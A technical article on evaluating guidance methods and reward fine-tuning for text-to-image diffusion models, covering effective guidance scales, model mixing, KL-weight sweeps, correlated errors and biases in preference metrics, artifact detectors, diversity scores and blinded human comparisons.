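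The comparison, which the paper calls guidance-aware evaluation (GA-Eval), then needs three images per prompt: one from the new method, one from CFG at its default scale, and one from CFG at the effective scale. If the new method beats CFG at the default scale but not at the effective scale, a developer could have got the same gain by raising the CFG scale.

These are the results for SDXL on the 100 Pick-a-Pic prompts. The average covers HPSv2, ImageReward, the aesthetic score, PickScore and CLIPScore.

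| Method | Effective scale | HPSv2 wins over CFG at 5.5 | HPSv2 wins over matched CFG | Average wins over CFG at 5.5 | Average wins over matched CFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 13.51 | 90% | 74% | 73% | 69% |
| CFG++ | 8.91 | 82% | 68% | 61% | 58% |
| SAG | 8.14 | 75% | 59% | 60% | 52% |
| TDG | 8.27 | 62% | 48% | 57% | 48% |
| SEG | 6.10 | 60% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| PAG | 5.98 | 61% | 48% | 52% | 45% |
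| FreeU | 7.47 | 52% | 42% | 46% | 40% |
| APG | 15.05 | 20% | 20% | 41% | 38% |

Every method had an effective scale above 5.5. Z-Sampling alternates denoising steps with steps that add noise back under weaker guidance, and the difference between the two guidance strengths amplifies the guidance. SAG, SEG and PAG add a push away from a deliberately weakened prediction, and much of that push is along d.

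Z-Sampling kept a clear lead over matched CFG. With only 100 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so several of the other results are consistent with no difference. On 3,200 prompts, Z-Sampling's HPSv2 win rate fell from 91% to 72%, which confirms both the inflation and the remaining lead.

A fair test can be made harder by sweeping the CFG scale instead of only matching it. Z-Sampling's average HPSv2 score was 29.31, against 28.80 for its matched CFG at 13.51, but plain CFG at 15.05 reached 29.30. CFG at 15.05 also had almost the same ImageReward as Z-Sampling, but its aesthetic score was lower, at 5.992 against 6.118. Z-Sampling's advantage may therefore be that it reaches a high HPSv2 score with less damage to appearance. The advantage also depends on the generator. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, Z-Sampling won only 40% of HPSv2 comparisons with default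 CFG.

In GA-Eval, a win over matched CFG shows that the method has an effect that no CFG scale can produce, but it doesn't show that people would like the result. The remainder, perpendicular to d, could increase saturation in a different way and raise scores on the same biased metrics.

### A method built to win, and one that loses

The researchers invented transcendent diffusion guidance (TDG) to show how easily a useless method can appear to work. TDG replaces half the words in the prompt with blanks, runs the network on the damaged prompt, and pushes the image away from both the resulting prediction and the one for an empty prompt. They searched over TDG's two settings for the highest HPSv2 win rate against ordinary CFG.

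On the 3,200 prompts, TDG won 67% of HPSv2 comparisons with CFG at a scale of 5.5, but only 47% with CFG at 8.31, TDG's effective scale. The first comparison alone could have made TDG look like an advance. HPSv3 is similarly sensitive to the guidance scale, since TDG's win rate on that metric fell from 59% to 49% once the scales matched.

APG has the opposite problem. It reduces saturation, so metrics that favour saturation are likely to penalise it, and it won only 20% of HPSv2 comparisons with CFG at 5.5. *Guidance Matters* concludes that these metrics can't reflect APG's real performance. This is plausible, but the paper's results are not quite consistent. Its table of averages gives APG a higher mean HPSv2 than default CFG, 28.70 against 28.51, which is hard to reconcile with the 20% win rate unless APG scored much higher on a few images. The same table lists identical results for Pick-a-Pic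 and the 3,200-prompt set, so at least one block of it is probably a copying error.

The two papers also made different comparisons. Sadat and colleagues compared APG with CFG at the same high scale, where CFG's colours are at their worst. *Guidance Matters* mainly compared APG at 15 with CFG at 5.5, a scale that a developer might use in practice. APG could make a scale of 15 tolerable and still be no better than CFG at a moderate scale. To find out whether it is better, people would have to compare the two methods with each at its own best setting.

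### Mixing the base model with the tuned one

A fine-tuned generator has a similar dial. Mixing its predictions with the base model's, in proportions w and 1 − w, changes the effective KL weight from β to β/w without further training. Jin and colleagues call this reinforcement learning guidance (RLG). At w = 0 the mixture is the base model, at w = 1 it is the tuned model, and above 1 it goes further than training did. The result β/w follows because each prediction corresponds to the gradient of a log-probability, so the mixture corresponds to the gradient of

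log[p_base(x)^(1−w) · p_tuned(x)^w]

If training reached the tilted distribution, the powers of p_base add up to one and the reward term r(x)/β is multiplied by w.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in this argument. Mixing the predictions for noisy images does not in general sample the mixed distribution of finished images. Several of their tests also used models trained with GRPO, the method behind Flow-GRPO, and GRPO's ideal result doesn't have the form the argument assumes. For those models, β/w is still a useful way to think about the guidance scale, but the argument doesn't prove that it holds.

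Their test on legible text used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium:

| Weight w | Text accuracy | Aesthetic score | Aesthetic points lost per percentage point of accuracy gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.543 | 5.40 | – |
| 0.4 | 0.785 | 5.28 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | 0.838 | 5.25 | 0.006 |
| 1.0 (tuned model) | 0.886 | 5.20 | 0.010 |
| 1.2 | 0.894 | 5.17 | 0.038 |
| 1.6 | 0.910 | 5.13 | 0.025 |
| 2.2 | 0.921 | 5.07 | 0.055 |
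| 2.8 | 0.930 | 5.00 | 0.078 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, compares each row with the one above. Tuning the base model lowered the aesthetic score by 0.20 and raised accuracy by 34.3 percentage points. Increasing the guidance scale from 1.0 to 2.8, where the effective KL weight is about 0.36β, lowered the aesthetic score by another 0.20 but raised accuracy by only 4.4 points. Jin and colleagues describe this increase as having little impact on the aesthetic score. The drop is small, but it is as large as the drop from all of the training, and the accuracy gain is only about an eighth as large.

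At higher guidance scales, even the target reward can stop rising. Jin and colleagues tested a model trained to produce images that compress badly. Its compression ratio rose from 1.35 at w = 1 to 1.43 at w = 1.6, then fell to 1.37 at w = 3. Lowering the KL weight of the tilted distribution never lowers its average reward, so if the compression ratio tracks the reward used in training, the samples at w = 3 no longer come from the distribution that the formula describes.

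Their preference test shows a weaker warning sign. As the guidance scale w increased from 1.4 to 2.2 on a tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the average PickScore rose from 23.48 to 23.58 and the aesthetic score from 6.54 to 6.64. But ImageReward fell from 1.40 to 1.39, and the win rate over the tuned model, as measured by PickScore, fell from 75% to 74%. These changes are tiny, but the average PickScore rose without wins on more prompts.

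Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, use the same mixture for models fine-tuned directly on people's choices. On SDXL, PickScore, CLIP similarity and HPSv3 generally rose until the weight w reached about 6, then fell. This peak is far above the range Jin and colleagues tested, probably because the fine-tuning was much gentler, with a learning rate about 21 times smaller than in the earlier work it builds on. A small difference between two models needs a large multiplier. A value of w is therefore meaningful only for a particular model, and a developer who changes the length of training has to repeat the sweep. Scores also fell less for models with less training when w was too high.

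### Cheap sweeps of the KL weight

Comparing values of β by training requires a separate run for each. Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) report in *DeRaDiff* that one SDXL fine-tuning run takes about 336 GPU hours, so testing five values takes about 1,680. Their method trains once, at a single β called the anchor, and approximates the results of other values during sampling.

It applies the same mixture to samplers that add random noise. At each step, both models draw the next noisy image from a Gaussian with the same variance σ² but different means, μ_base and μ_tuned. Raising the two densities to the powers 1 − λ and λ and multiplying them gives an exponent of

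−[(1 − λ)‖x − μ_base‖² + λ‖x − μ_tuned‖²] / (2σ²)

Completing the square shows that this is another Gaussian, with variance σ² and mean

μ_new = (1 − λ) · μ_base + λ · μ_tuned

The effective KL weight is β/λ. For example, the sampler uses λ = 0.25 to imitate β = 8,000 from an anchor trained at β = 2,000. As with RLG, combining the models step by step only approximates combining their final distributions.

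Manujith and colleagues checked the approximation by also training SDXL separately at every value. These are the average scores over 500 prompts, multiplied by 100, with an anchor at 2,000:

| KL weight β | PickScore, trained | PickScore, imitated | HPSv2, trained | HPSv2, imitated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 22.73 | 22.43 | 28.69 | 28.52 |
| 1,000 | 23.14 | 22.96 | 29.19 | 29.18 |
| 2,000 (anchor) | 23.13 | 23.13 | 29.21 | 29.21 |
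| 5,000 | 23.11 | 23.12 | 29.16 | 29.11 |
| 8,000 | 23.12 | 23.09 | 29.10 | 29.02 |
| 10,000 | 23.08 | 23.05 | 29.03 | 28.97 |

Both trained scores drop sharply at β = 500, and so does CLIP similarity, which falls to 0.363 from 0.376 at β = 1,000. A developer could have seen from the imitated scores that β = 500 was too low.

The imitated scores aren't accurate enough to identify the best of the remaining values. Between 1,000 and 10,000 the trained PickScores differ by only 0.06, while the typical error of an imitated score is about 0.04. The errors have to be compared with the differences between settings because PickScore's zero is arbitrary. The paper instead expresses them as percentages of the average score, all below 0.5%, which makes them look negligible. The imitated PickScores are highest at 2,000, whereas the trained ones are highest at 1,000, by a margin too small to matter.

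The approximation is better for λ between 0 and 1, where it interpolates between the two models, than for λ above 1, where it extrapolates and can produce artifacts. The paper suggests that the artifacts may occur because the combined variance becomes invalid. But when the two models have equal variances, the weights cancel and the combined variance is σ² for any λ, so errors in the networks' predictions are a more likely cause.

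This favours training the anchor with a weak penalty and then moving back towards the base model. Manujith and colleagues did this with the over-optimised model at β = 500. Setting λ to 0.25 imitated β = 2,000 and recovered much of the detail and style of the model trained at that value, though they warn that some images look different even when the scores match. To make a final choice, they suggest sweeping λ to find a promising range and training only there. Sampling takes two network passes per step instead of one, but the extra compute is small compared with the training it saves.

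### Rules for choosing a setting

Every sweep ends with someone picking a number, whether it is a CFG scale, a mixing weight or a KL weight. The simplest defensible rule limits how much each held-out metric may lose. With T for the target score, H_j for the held-out metrics and s for the setting, the developer chooses the s that

maximises T(s), subject to H_j(s) ≥ H_j(reference) − δ_j for every j

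The reference is the base model or, when choosing a CFG scale, the generator's usual scale. The limits δ_j have to be fixed before the sweep, because anyone who has seen the results may be tempted to set them just wide enough to admit a favourite setting. For preference models, the limits can be derived from the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a loss of 0.2 points on PickScore's usual scale corresponds to winning 45% of comparisons with the reference.

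In the text-rendering sweep, if the aesthetic score may fall at most 0.25 points below the base model's 5.40, the setting to choose is w = 1.2, with an accuracy of 0.894. If it may fall by 0.30, the choice is w = 1.6, with an accuracy of 0.910. A cautious developer would require the whole confidence interval to stay within the limit, which usually means a weaker setting. On OneIG-Bench, a CFG scale of 8 gives the highest faithfulness if diversity may fall by no more than 0.025.

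Under such a rule, a large gain on the target can't offset a serious loss elsewhere, as it can in a composite score. But a limit on a metric never takes effect if the metric rises with the damage. A limit on HPSv2 would have allowed any CFG scale up to 20 for the astronaut. The limits should therefore include direct measurements of what strong guidance tends to spoil. Sadat and colleagues' colour measures are easy to copy. Saturation is the mean of the saturation channel of the image in HSV (hue, saturation, value), and contrast is the standard deviation of the pixels in greyscale. Both need an upper and a lower limit, because a grey image is also a failure.

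A developer who can't name limits in advance can at least discard any setting that another dominates, meaning the other is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. The remaining settings make up the Pareto front. Among the separately trained SDXL models, β = 1,000 dominates β = 500 because it scores higher on PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP similarity. The anchor at 2,000 dominates 8,000 and 10,000, which leaves 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 on the front.

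The Pareto front can rule out some settings, but it doesn't identify the best one. In the text-rendering sweep, every setting is on the front, including the base model, because each increase in the guidance scale raises accuracy and lowers the aesthetic score. Adding metrics makes the choice harder because it can bring settings back onto the front. A CFG scale of 10 is no more faithful than 8 and is less diverse, but it returns to the front when the reasoning score is included. A biased metric can keep a bad setting on the front in the same way.

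Fronts are more useful for comparing methods. Jiang and colleagues varied the guidance weight and plotted reward against FID and against diversity, so each method became a curve instead of a single point. If one method's curve shows more reward at every level of diversity, that method is better on those metrics whatever guidance weight its users choose. Comparing curves avoids the error that *Guidance Matters* found, in which a new method at a strong setting is compared with CFG at a weak one. In any comparison, the baseline should be tuned as much as the new method.

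Metrics used to choose the guidance scale can't also serve as proof that the choice was good. Suppose ten settings are equally good, and each one's average score has an independent random error with standard deviation e. The setting with the highest score will appear, on average, 1.54e better than it is. Using the same prompts and seeds for every setting makes the errors less independent, which reduces this exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it. Jin and colleagues' best GenEval result, 94.35% at w = 1.4, has a mild form of this problem because they found it by trying several weights on the official test prompts. The score at w = 1.6 was 94.25%, and a difference of 0.1 percentage points is too small to justify preferring either weight.

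Scoring the chosen setting again on new prompts corrects for a lucky score on the original prompts, but not for the metric's bias. If a developer picks a CFG scale because HPSv2 gives higher scores to saturated colour, it will do the same on the new prompts. The held-out metric has become a target, even though the developer only used it to choose a setting by hand. The final comparison therefore needs new prompts and either a metric that played no part in the choice or, better, people who don't know which image is which. It should include the reference at its usual setting.

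The final test also works only once. If people prefer the reference and the developer then tries a lower scale, those votes have influenced the choice of scale, so the next candidate needs different prompts and new votes.

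## Can the independent metrics be wrong together?

A held-out metric is independent only if its errors have different causes from the target score's errors. Excluding a metric from training doesn't change what it gets wrong. When Wang, Li and colleagues trained a generator on HPSv2, the held-out ImageReward score still rose as the pictures became over-saturated.

### How a shared error inflates a held-out score

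In the Gaussian model of selection, the target score is P = U + E, where U is quality and E is error. Now add a held-out metric with an error of its own:

H = U + F

Let U, E and F each have a variance of 1, let U be independent of both errors, and let ρ be the correlation between E and F. Selecting images by P raises any other Gaussian quantity in proportion to its covariance with P. For H, that covariance is 1 + ρ, so choosing the best of 16 images gives

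gain in H = 1.77 · (1 + ρ)/√2 = 1.25 · (1 + ρ)

| Correlation of errors, ρ | Gain in target score | Gain in H | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.50 | 0.62 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 1.87 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.25 |

At ρ = 0.5, H overstates the improvement by half. Even if all 16 candidates are equally good and their scores differ only by error, H still rises by 1.77 × 0.5 = 0.88.

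Adding more metrics of the same kind doesn't help. If the errors of five held-out metrics each correlate at 0.5 with the target's errors, each metric rises by about 1.87, and so does their average. All five then give nearly the same figure, which is 50% too high.

### Why the scores alone can't reveal it

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores can detect an error that all the metrics share. Any quantity h that varies between images can be added to quality and subtracted from every metric's error without changing any score, so the data fit both descriptions equally well.

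Here are two such descriptions of the same scores:

| | Variance of quality | Variance of shared error | Variance of each separate error | Gain in H | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared error | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.87 | 1.25 |
| No shared error | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.87 | 1.87 |

In both cases P and H have a correlation of 0.75. Only outside evidence about quality can show which row is true.

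Disagreement between metrics is no substitute for that evidence, because a shared error moves all the scores together. Averaging doesn't remove it either. If J metrics have errors with variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between each pair, then

variance of the average error = σ² · [1 + (J − 1)ρ]/J

so the J metrics are worth J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, five metrics are worth 1.7, and no number of them is worth more than two. Afrin and Shihab's own tests used scorers of text, and four of those were worth about 1.5.

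Human ratings, converted to the metrics' scale, can supply the outside evidence. A developer can subtract the ratings from each metric's scores to estimate its errors, then correlate the estimates. But any noise in the ratings enters the estimates for both metrics and looks like a shared error. If the noise has a variance of 0.5, two metrics with unrelated errors of variance 1 will appear to have errors with a correlation of 0.33. Afrin and Shihab show that subtracting a different set of ratings from each metric solves this problem, provided that the noise in the two sets is unrelated.

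### Backbones, data and common tastes

Published correlations between image metrics usually compare whole scores, so a high correlation can come from shared errors as well as from the quality of the images. *What makes a good metric?* (2024) compared CLIPScore with TIFA, VPEval and DSG, which all score an image using a model's answers to questions about it. The three question-based metrics had medium to strong correlations with each other, and the paper suggests that they may be interchangeable. CLIPScore had the weakest correlations with the rest, which could mean that it measures something different or only that it has more errors of its own.

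A metric whose errors differ from those of other metrics can still be a poor check if it doesn't track quality well. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compared metrics with human scores in eight categories of prompt. ImageReward's rank correlation with the human scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.73, and PickScore's from 0.14 to 0.52. No metric was best in every category.

A shared backbone is a reason to expect metrics to share errors, which is why the ICML 2026 case study on steering treated its checks as proxies. But it is a poor guide on its own. PickScore and HPSv2 start from the same CLIP network, yet *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) found that they favour opposite kinds of brightness, composition and colour.

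ImageReward and HPS, by contrast, have different backbones but a similar bias. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues started from noise that gave a picture of an Asian, Black or Latino person for a neutral prompt, such as a doctor at work in a hospital. Using three fast generators, they then adjusted the noise to raise one score at a time and classified the person in the resulting picture.

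| Score optimised | Non-White subjects who became White |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP similarity | 36.2% |
| PickScore | 21% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 20% |
| Fine detail (control) | 20% |

The paper states the first three figures, and the others come from applying the same average to its detailed results. The control is a formula that rewards fine detail and has no training data, so optimisation produces about 20% without any learned preference. HPS and ImageReward are far above that level, while PickScore and the aesthetic predictor are close to it.

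A CLIP network also classified the pictures, by comparing each one with portraits of people who had stated their own race. The 36.2% for CLIP similarity is the least certain result because optimisation and measurement used similar networks. ImageReward is built on BLIP, so a quirk of CLIP is less likely to explain its result.

The bias also appears without any optimisation. Abdel Magid and colleagues scored sets of pictures that differed mainly in the subject's race or gender, and HPS and ImageReward generally ranked White subjects highest, even for prompts such as "dishonest". Both models were trained with prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection written by real users. These prompts may be part of the cause, along with the image generators and annotators used to produce the training data.

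If a generator trained on HPS began to produce more White subjects, its ImageReward score would probably rise too. Its PickScore might not, but PickScore has a different bias. Optimising for PickScore increased the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual, on average by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. A developer can detect both problems with simple counts of who appears in the pictures and how they are dressed.

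### When people disagreed with the preference scores

Ba and colleagues conclude that preference models built on CLIP and BLIP inherit CLIP's tendency to give detailed images low scores. Their accuracy figures support this for ImageReward, which scored the more detailed image higher in only 58.0% of pairs. The figure was 71.6% for HPSv2 and 75.4% for PickScore, so learning from people's choices seems to have removed much of the bias in those two models.

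Their training results are stronger evidence of shared error. They used reward gradients to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo on several rewards, including PickScore and a combination of their own two scorers, ICT and HP:

| Measure | Base model | Trained on PickScore | Trained on ICT and HP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 22.03 | 22.72 | 22.15 |
| ImageReward | 0.955 | 1.106 | 1.011 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.555 | 6.924 | 6.558 |
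| HPSv2 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.277 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.340 | 0.332 | 0.345 |
| GenEval, overall | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| GenEval, colours | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The PickScore-trained generator scored highest on PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic score. But when ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts, they preferred the ICT and HP generator 71% of the time. Ba and colleagues also saw distorted style and colour in the PickScore-trained generator's images. The two held-out metrics, ImageReward and the aesthetic score, were therefore wrong in the same way as the target, while GenEval, which checks objects and colours, matched the annotators' preference.

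The annotators' votes don't settle whether training on PickScore made the images worse than the base model's. Annotators compared Ba and colleagues' generators with both the base model and the PickScore-trained model, so the Bradley–Terry formula can be used to estimate indirectly how often the PickScore-trained model would beat the base model. The estimate is 45% based on the results for the generator trained on ICT and HP, but 60% based on the results for a generator trained on HP alone.

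### A test with visible defects

Hong and colleagues found bent rackets and duplicated limbs with every reward they trained on, so they tested whether the scorers could detect such defects. They made 202 pairs, each with one clean and one defective image for the same prompt. A scorer got one point for giving the clean image the higher score and half a point for a tie.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Defective image higher | Accuracy |
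|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Prompt-match judge | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

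Random guessing would give between 43% and 57% in 95% of such tests. HPS and DeQA are within that range. The aesthetic predictor and MANIQA are below it, so they gave defective images the better score more often than chance would explain. If a developer trained on HPS and held out the aesthetic score and DeQA, a rise in all three would not show whether malformed limbs had become more or less common.

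UnifiedReward and the detector have a different weakness, which is that they often gave both images in a pair the same score. UnifiedReward did so in 46% of pairs and the detector in 71%. When their scores differed, each was right 78% of the time. Training on them does little to discourage or encourage defects.

ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' own detector. It uses the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge whether an image contains artifacts, and its score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They didn't retrain the model but used an automatic procedure to rewrite the question repeatedly, with about 200 labelled images to find mistakes and select the best wordings. The final version covers lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate surrealism. If the 202 test pairs include any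 of the labelled images, the 80% figure is too optimistic.

### Does a detector survive being used as a reward?

Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to their earlier training rewards. These are GPT-4o's grades for the seven-billion-weight Janus-Pro, without and with ArtifactReward:

| Other reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.416 → 0.426 | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.653 → 0.582 |
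| Detector | 0.445 → 0.447 | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.544 → 0.547 |
| Prompt-match judge | 0.442 → 0.467 | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.598 → 0.584 |
| HPS and detector | 0.478 → 0.478 | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.676 → 0.588 |

Realism rose in every run and ended well above the base model's 0.547, so the detector was useful as a reward. Aesthetic grades fell, probably because the colours were less exaggerated.

After this training, a high ArtifactReward score is no longer evidence that the images are free of defects. The detector was wrong on 39 of the 202 pairs, and training now favours whatever defects it misses. GPT-4o's grades are better evidence, though GPT-4o and Qwen are both vision-language models and may miss the same defects. Measuring the detector's accuracy on new pairs made from the retrained generator's images would test it directly. If accuracy has fallen from 80% towards 50%, the detector needs new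 examples.

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) use detectors more cautiously. They trained a preference model on about five million blind votes from the public leaderboard run by Arena, where several of them work. During training, they randomly changed the images' brightness, contrast and saturation to make the model less sensitive to these properties. Even so, when they optimised the generator FLUX.2-dev for this model's score alone, the score kept rising while image quality soon levelled off and then declined.

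They therefore added detectors for known failures, such as garbled text that nobody asked for. For failures that are hard to judge from one picture, such as a drift towards photorealism when the prompt asks for a cartoon, the detector compares the picture with the base model's output. Each detector acts as a veto on the preference score z, which they standardise to have a mean of zero:

safeguarded score = z − v · max(z, 0)

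Here v is 1 if a detector finds a failure and 0 otherwise. When v = 1, an image with z = 1.2 gets 0, while one with z = −0.5 keeps its −0.5. Passing the detector adds nothing to an image's score, so a generator can't raise its reward just by producing images that look especially clean to the detector. But a flawed image with a high score keeps that score if the detectors miss the flaw, which leaves some pressure towards such failures.

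### Failures that grow while the average improves

An accurate measure of overall success can improve while a particular failure becomes more common. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a learned reward that scored camera images. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, and the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. Both rose as attempts that achieved very little became less common. Training on the simulator's true record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and left the rate of wrong-drawer openings almost unchanged.

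The reward model scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. The many easy failures raised the overall figure and made the model look reliable. A preference model's overall agreement with people can hide a weakness in the same way.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with the tilted distribution. Under weak optimisation, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above that of the outcomes it can replace. Suppose 60% of a base model's pictures are dull, 30% are good and 10% are attractive but have an extra limb, and that these score 0, 2 and 1.5. With β = 1, the tilted distribution has 68% good pictures and 14% with an extra limb, so extra limbs become more common even though the reward model scores good pictures higher.

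To check for this before any training, a developer can sort a few hundred of the base model's pictures by type of defect and compare each type's average target score with the overall average. In the robot experiments, Luo and colleagues applied a check of this kind in nine studies, and its predictions were correct in all nine. The check can't cover defects that the base model never produces.

### Measuring diversity

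Metrics that score one image at a time can't detect repetition across images, even if their errors are independent. Jena and colleagues show six pictures of an astronaut on a rainbow unicorn, generated by a version of SDXL trained on PickScore. Each picture scores highly, but the set has lost the variety of poses and backgrounds seen in the base model's pictures.

The usual measure generates n images from one prompt with different seeds and averages the distance between every pair:

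diversity = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} distance(x_i, x_j)

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) does this for 40 prompts with 40 images each, which gives 780 pairs per prompt. It measures distance separately with CLIP embeddings and with DreamSim, a network fine-tuned on people's judgements of similarity.

An average distance can hide clusters. The Vendi score estimates the number of effectively different images instead. As *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (2026) defines it, the calculation starts with a table of the similarities between all n images, divided by n. With λ_i for the eigenvalues of this table, which add up to one,

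Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i)

The Vendi score of n images is 1 if they are all identical and n if they have nothing in common. Two sets of 40 images can have the same average distance between pairs, 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, but different Vendi scores. If a set consists of two completely different pictures, each repeated 20 times, its score is 2. If every pair of images is 0.51 apart, the score is about 12.5. Because the maximum is n, two models can be compared only with the same number of images per prompt. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) uses eight, so its scores can't exceed 8.

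The features determine which kinds of repetition either measure can detect. *Diversify Diffusion* uses SSCD, which is sensitive to composition but designed to ignore changes in colour and lighting, so it would be poor at detecting that every picture has acquired the same dark tone. Detecting repeated faces calls for features from a face-recognition network. Abdel Magid and colleagues' results also show why the subjects' apparent race and gender should be counted separately, since the people could become more alike while the poses and settings stay varied.

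FID rises when a model's style changes and also when its images lose variety, so a higher FID doesn't show which has happened. Jena and colleagues propose a spectral distance that compares only how spread out the two models' images are, so a uniform change of style doesn't count against the trained model. High diversity still doesn't prove quality, because broken images can differ greatly from one another.

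### Adding metrics to the reward

Optimising a held-out metric as well can improve the images, but the metric is then no longer an independent check on them. In the Gaussian model with unrelated errors, selecting on the average of P and H instead of P alone raises the gain in quality from 1.25 to 1.44. The gain in H, however, rises from 1.25, which was accurate, to 2.16, which is 50% more than the true gain.

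The benefit depends on how the errors are correlated. The gain in quality is only 1.33 if the correlation is 0.5, but 1.58 if it is −0.5. Opposite biases may explain why *Follow-Your-Preference++*, which studied inpainting, got its best results from an ensemble of reward models. The ensemble's preferences for brightness, composition and colour fell between those of HPSv2 and PickScore.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses extra metrics without adding them to the reward. For each image in a batch, the method calculates the share of the other images that the image beats on the target, then subtracts its average share on two auxiliary metrics, the aesthetic score and ImageReward. An image that beats 95% of the batch on legible text but only 20% and 30% on the auxiliary metrics gets 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. The method treats a high value as a sign that the target score is unreliable. It applies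 the KL penalty only to the images with the highest values, about 10% of the total, and periodically resets the reference model to the current one so that the penalty doesn't halt progress.

It also multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance to the most similar other image in the group, measured with DINOv3 features. Images without a positive advantage get no bonus for being different, so the generator isn't rewarded for producing strange failures.

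These are the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval:

| Training | GenEval | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.63 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 22.40 | 28.2 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 4.80 | 0.73 | 21.92 | 28.4 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| Penalty on every image | 0.81 | 5.15 | 0.97 | 22.50 | 28.7 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
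| GARDO without diversity term | 0.95 | 5.01 | 0.90 | 22.10 | 28.6 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 5.09 | 0.95 | 22.34 | 29.4 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO matched the GenEval score of training with no penalty and did much less damage. But He and colleagues list the aesthetic score and ImageReward among the "unseen" metrics, although both helped decide which images to penalise. Both ended above the base model's scores. Of the three per-image metrics that played no part in training, CLIPScore rose, but PickScore and HPSv3 ended slightly below the base model's scores. The diversity measure isn't independent either, because it uses the DINOv3 features that the method rewarded.

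The table also doesn't show how much choosing images by disagreement helps. GARDO combines the selective penalty with the resets, and no run in the table penalises a random 10% of images for comparison.

Disagreement between the target and the auxiliary metrics is most informative when they measure quite different things, as they do here. If the target were HPSv2 and the auxiliary metric ImageReward, an over-saturated picture could score highly on both and avoid the penalty. Afrin and Shihab's result applies to both training and evaluation.

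### Blinded comparisons by people

People can detect a failure that no one thought to build a metric for, such as strangers appearing in a landscape. But of the 37 papers surveyed in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), 17 relied entirely on automatic measures. Only four disclosed how many ratings each image received.

In a blinded comparison, participants see two images for the same prompt, in random order and without being told which model made which. In *Alchemist* (2025), for example, three trained assessors judge each pair and the majority decides. They rate relevance to the prompt, aesthetic quality, complexity and defects separately, so an image can win on aesthetic quality and still lose on defects. A binomial test then checks whether the win rate differs from 50%. Testing four criteria at a 5% threshold each gives up to a 19%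 chance of at least one false alarm if the results are independent, so the developer should name the main criterion in advance.

The number of prompts needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of p at the 5% level, a study needs about

n = [0.98 + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

| True win rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 780 |
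| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |

This assumes one verdict per prompt. Extra votes on the same pair add less information, by the same formula that discounts similar metrics. Wang, Chen and colleagues collected 420 votes on general quality when they tested *GDRO*, from 21 people who judged the same 20 sets of images. If votes on the same set have a correlation of 0.3, the 420 votes are equivalent to 420/(1 + 20 × 0.3) = 60 independent votes. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2025) collected 2,475 votes across three studies, with 33 participants making 25 comparisons in each. For such a study, the number of different prompts matters as much as the total number of votes.

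A per-image score can't detect repetition, and neither can people who see only one image from each model. Showing participants a grid of images from four or more seeds per model lets them judge variety too.

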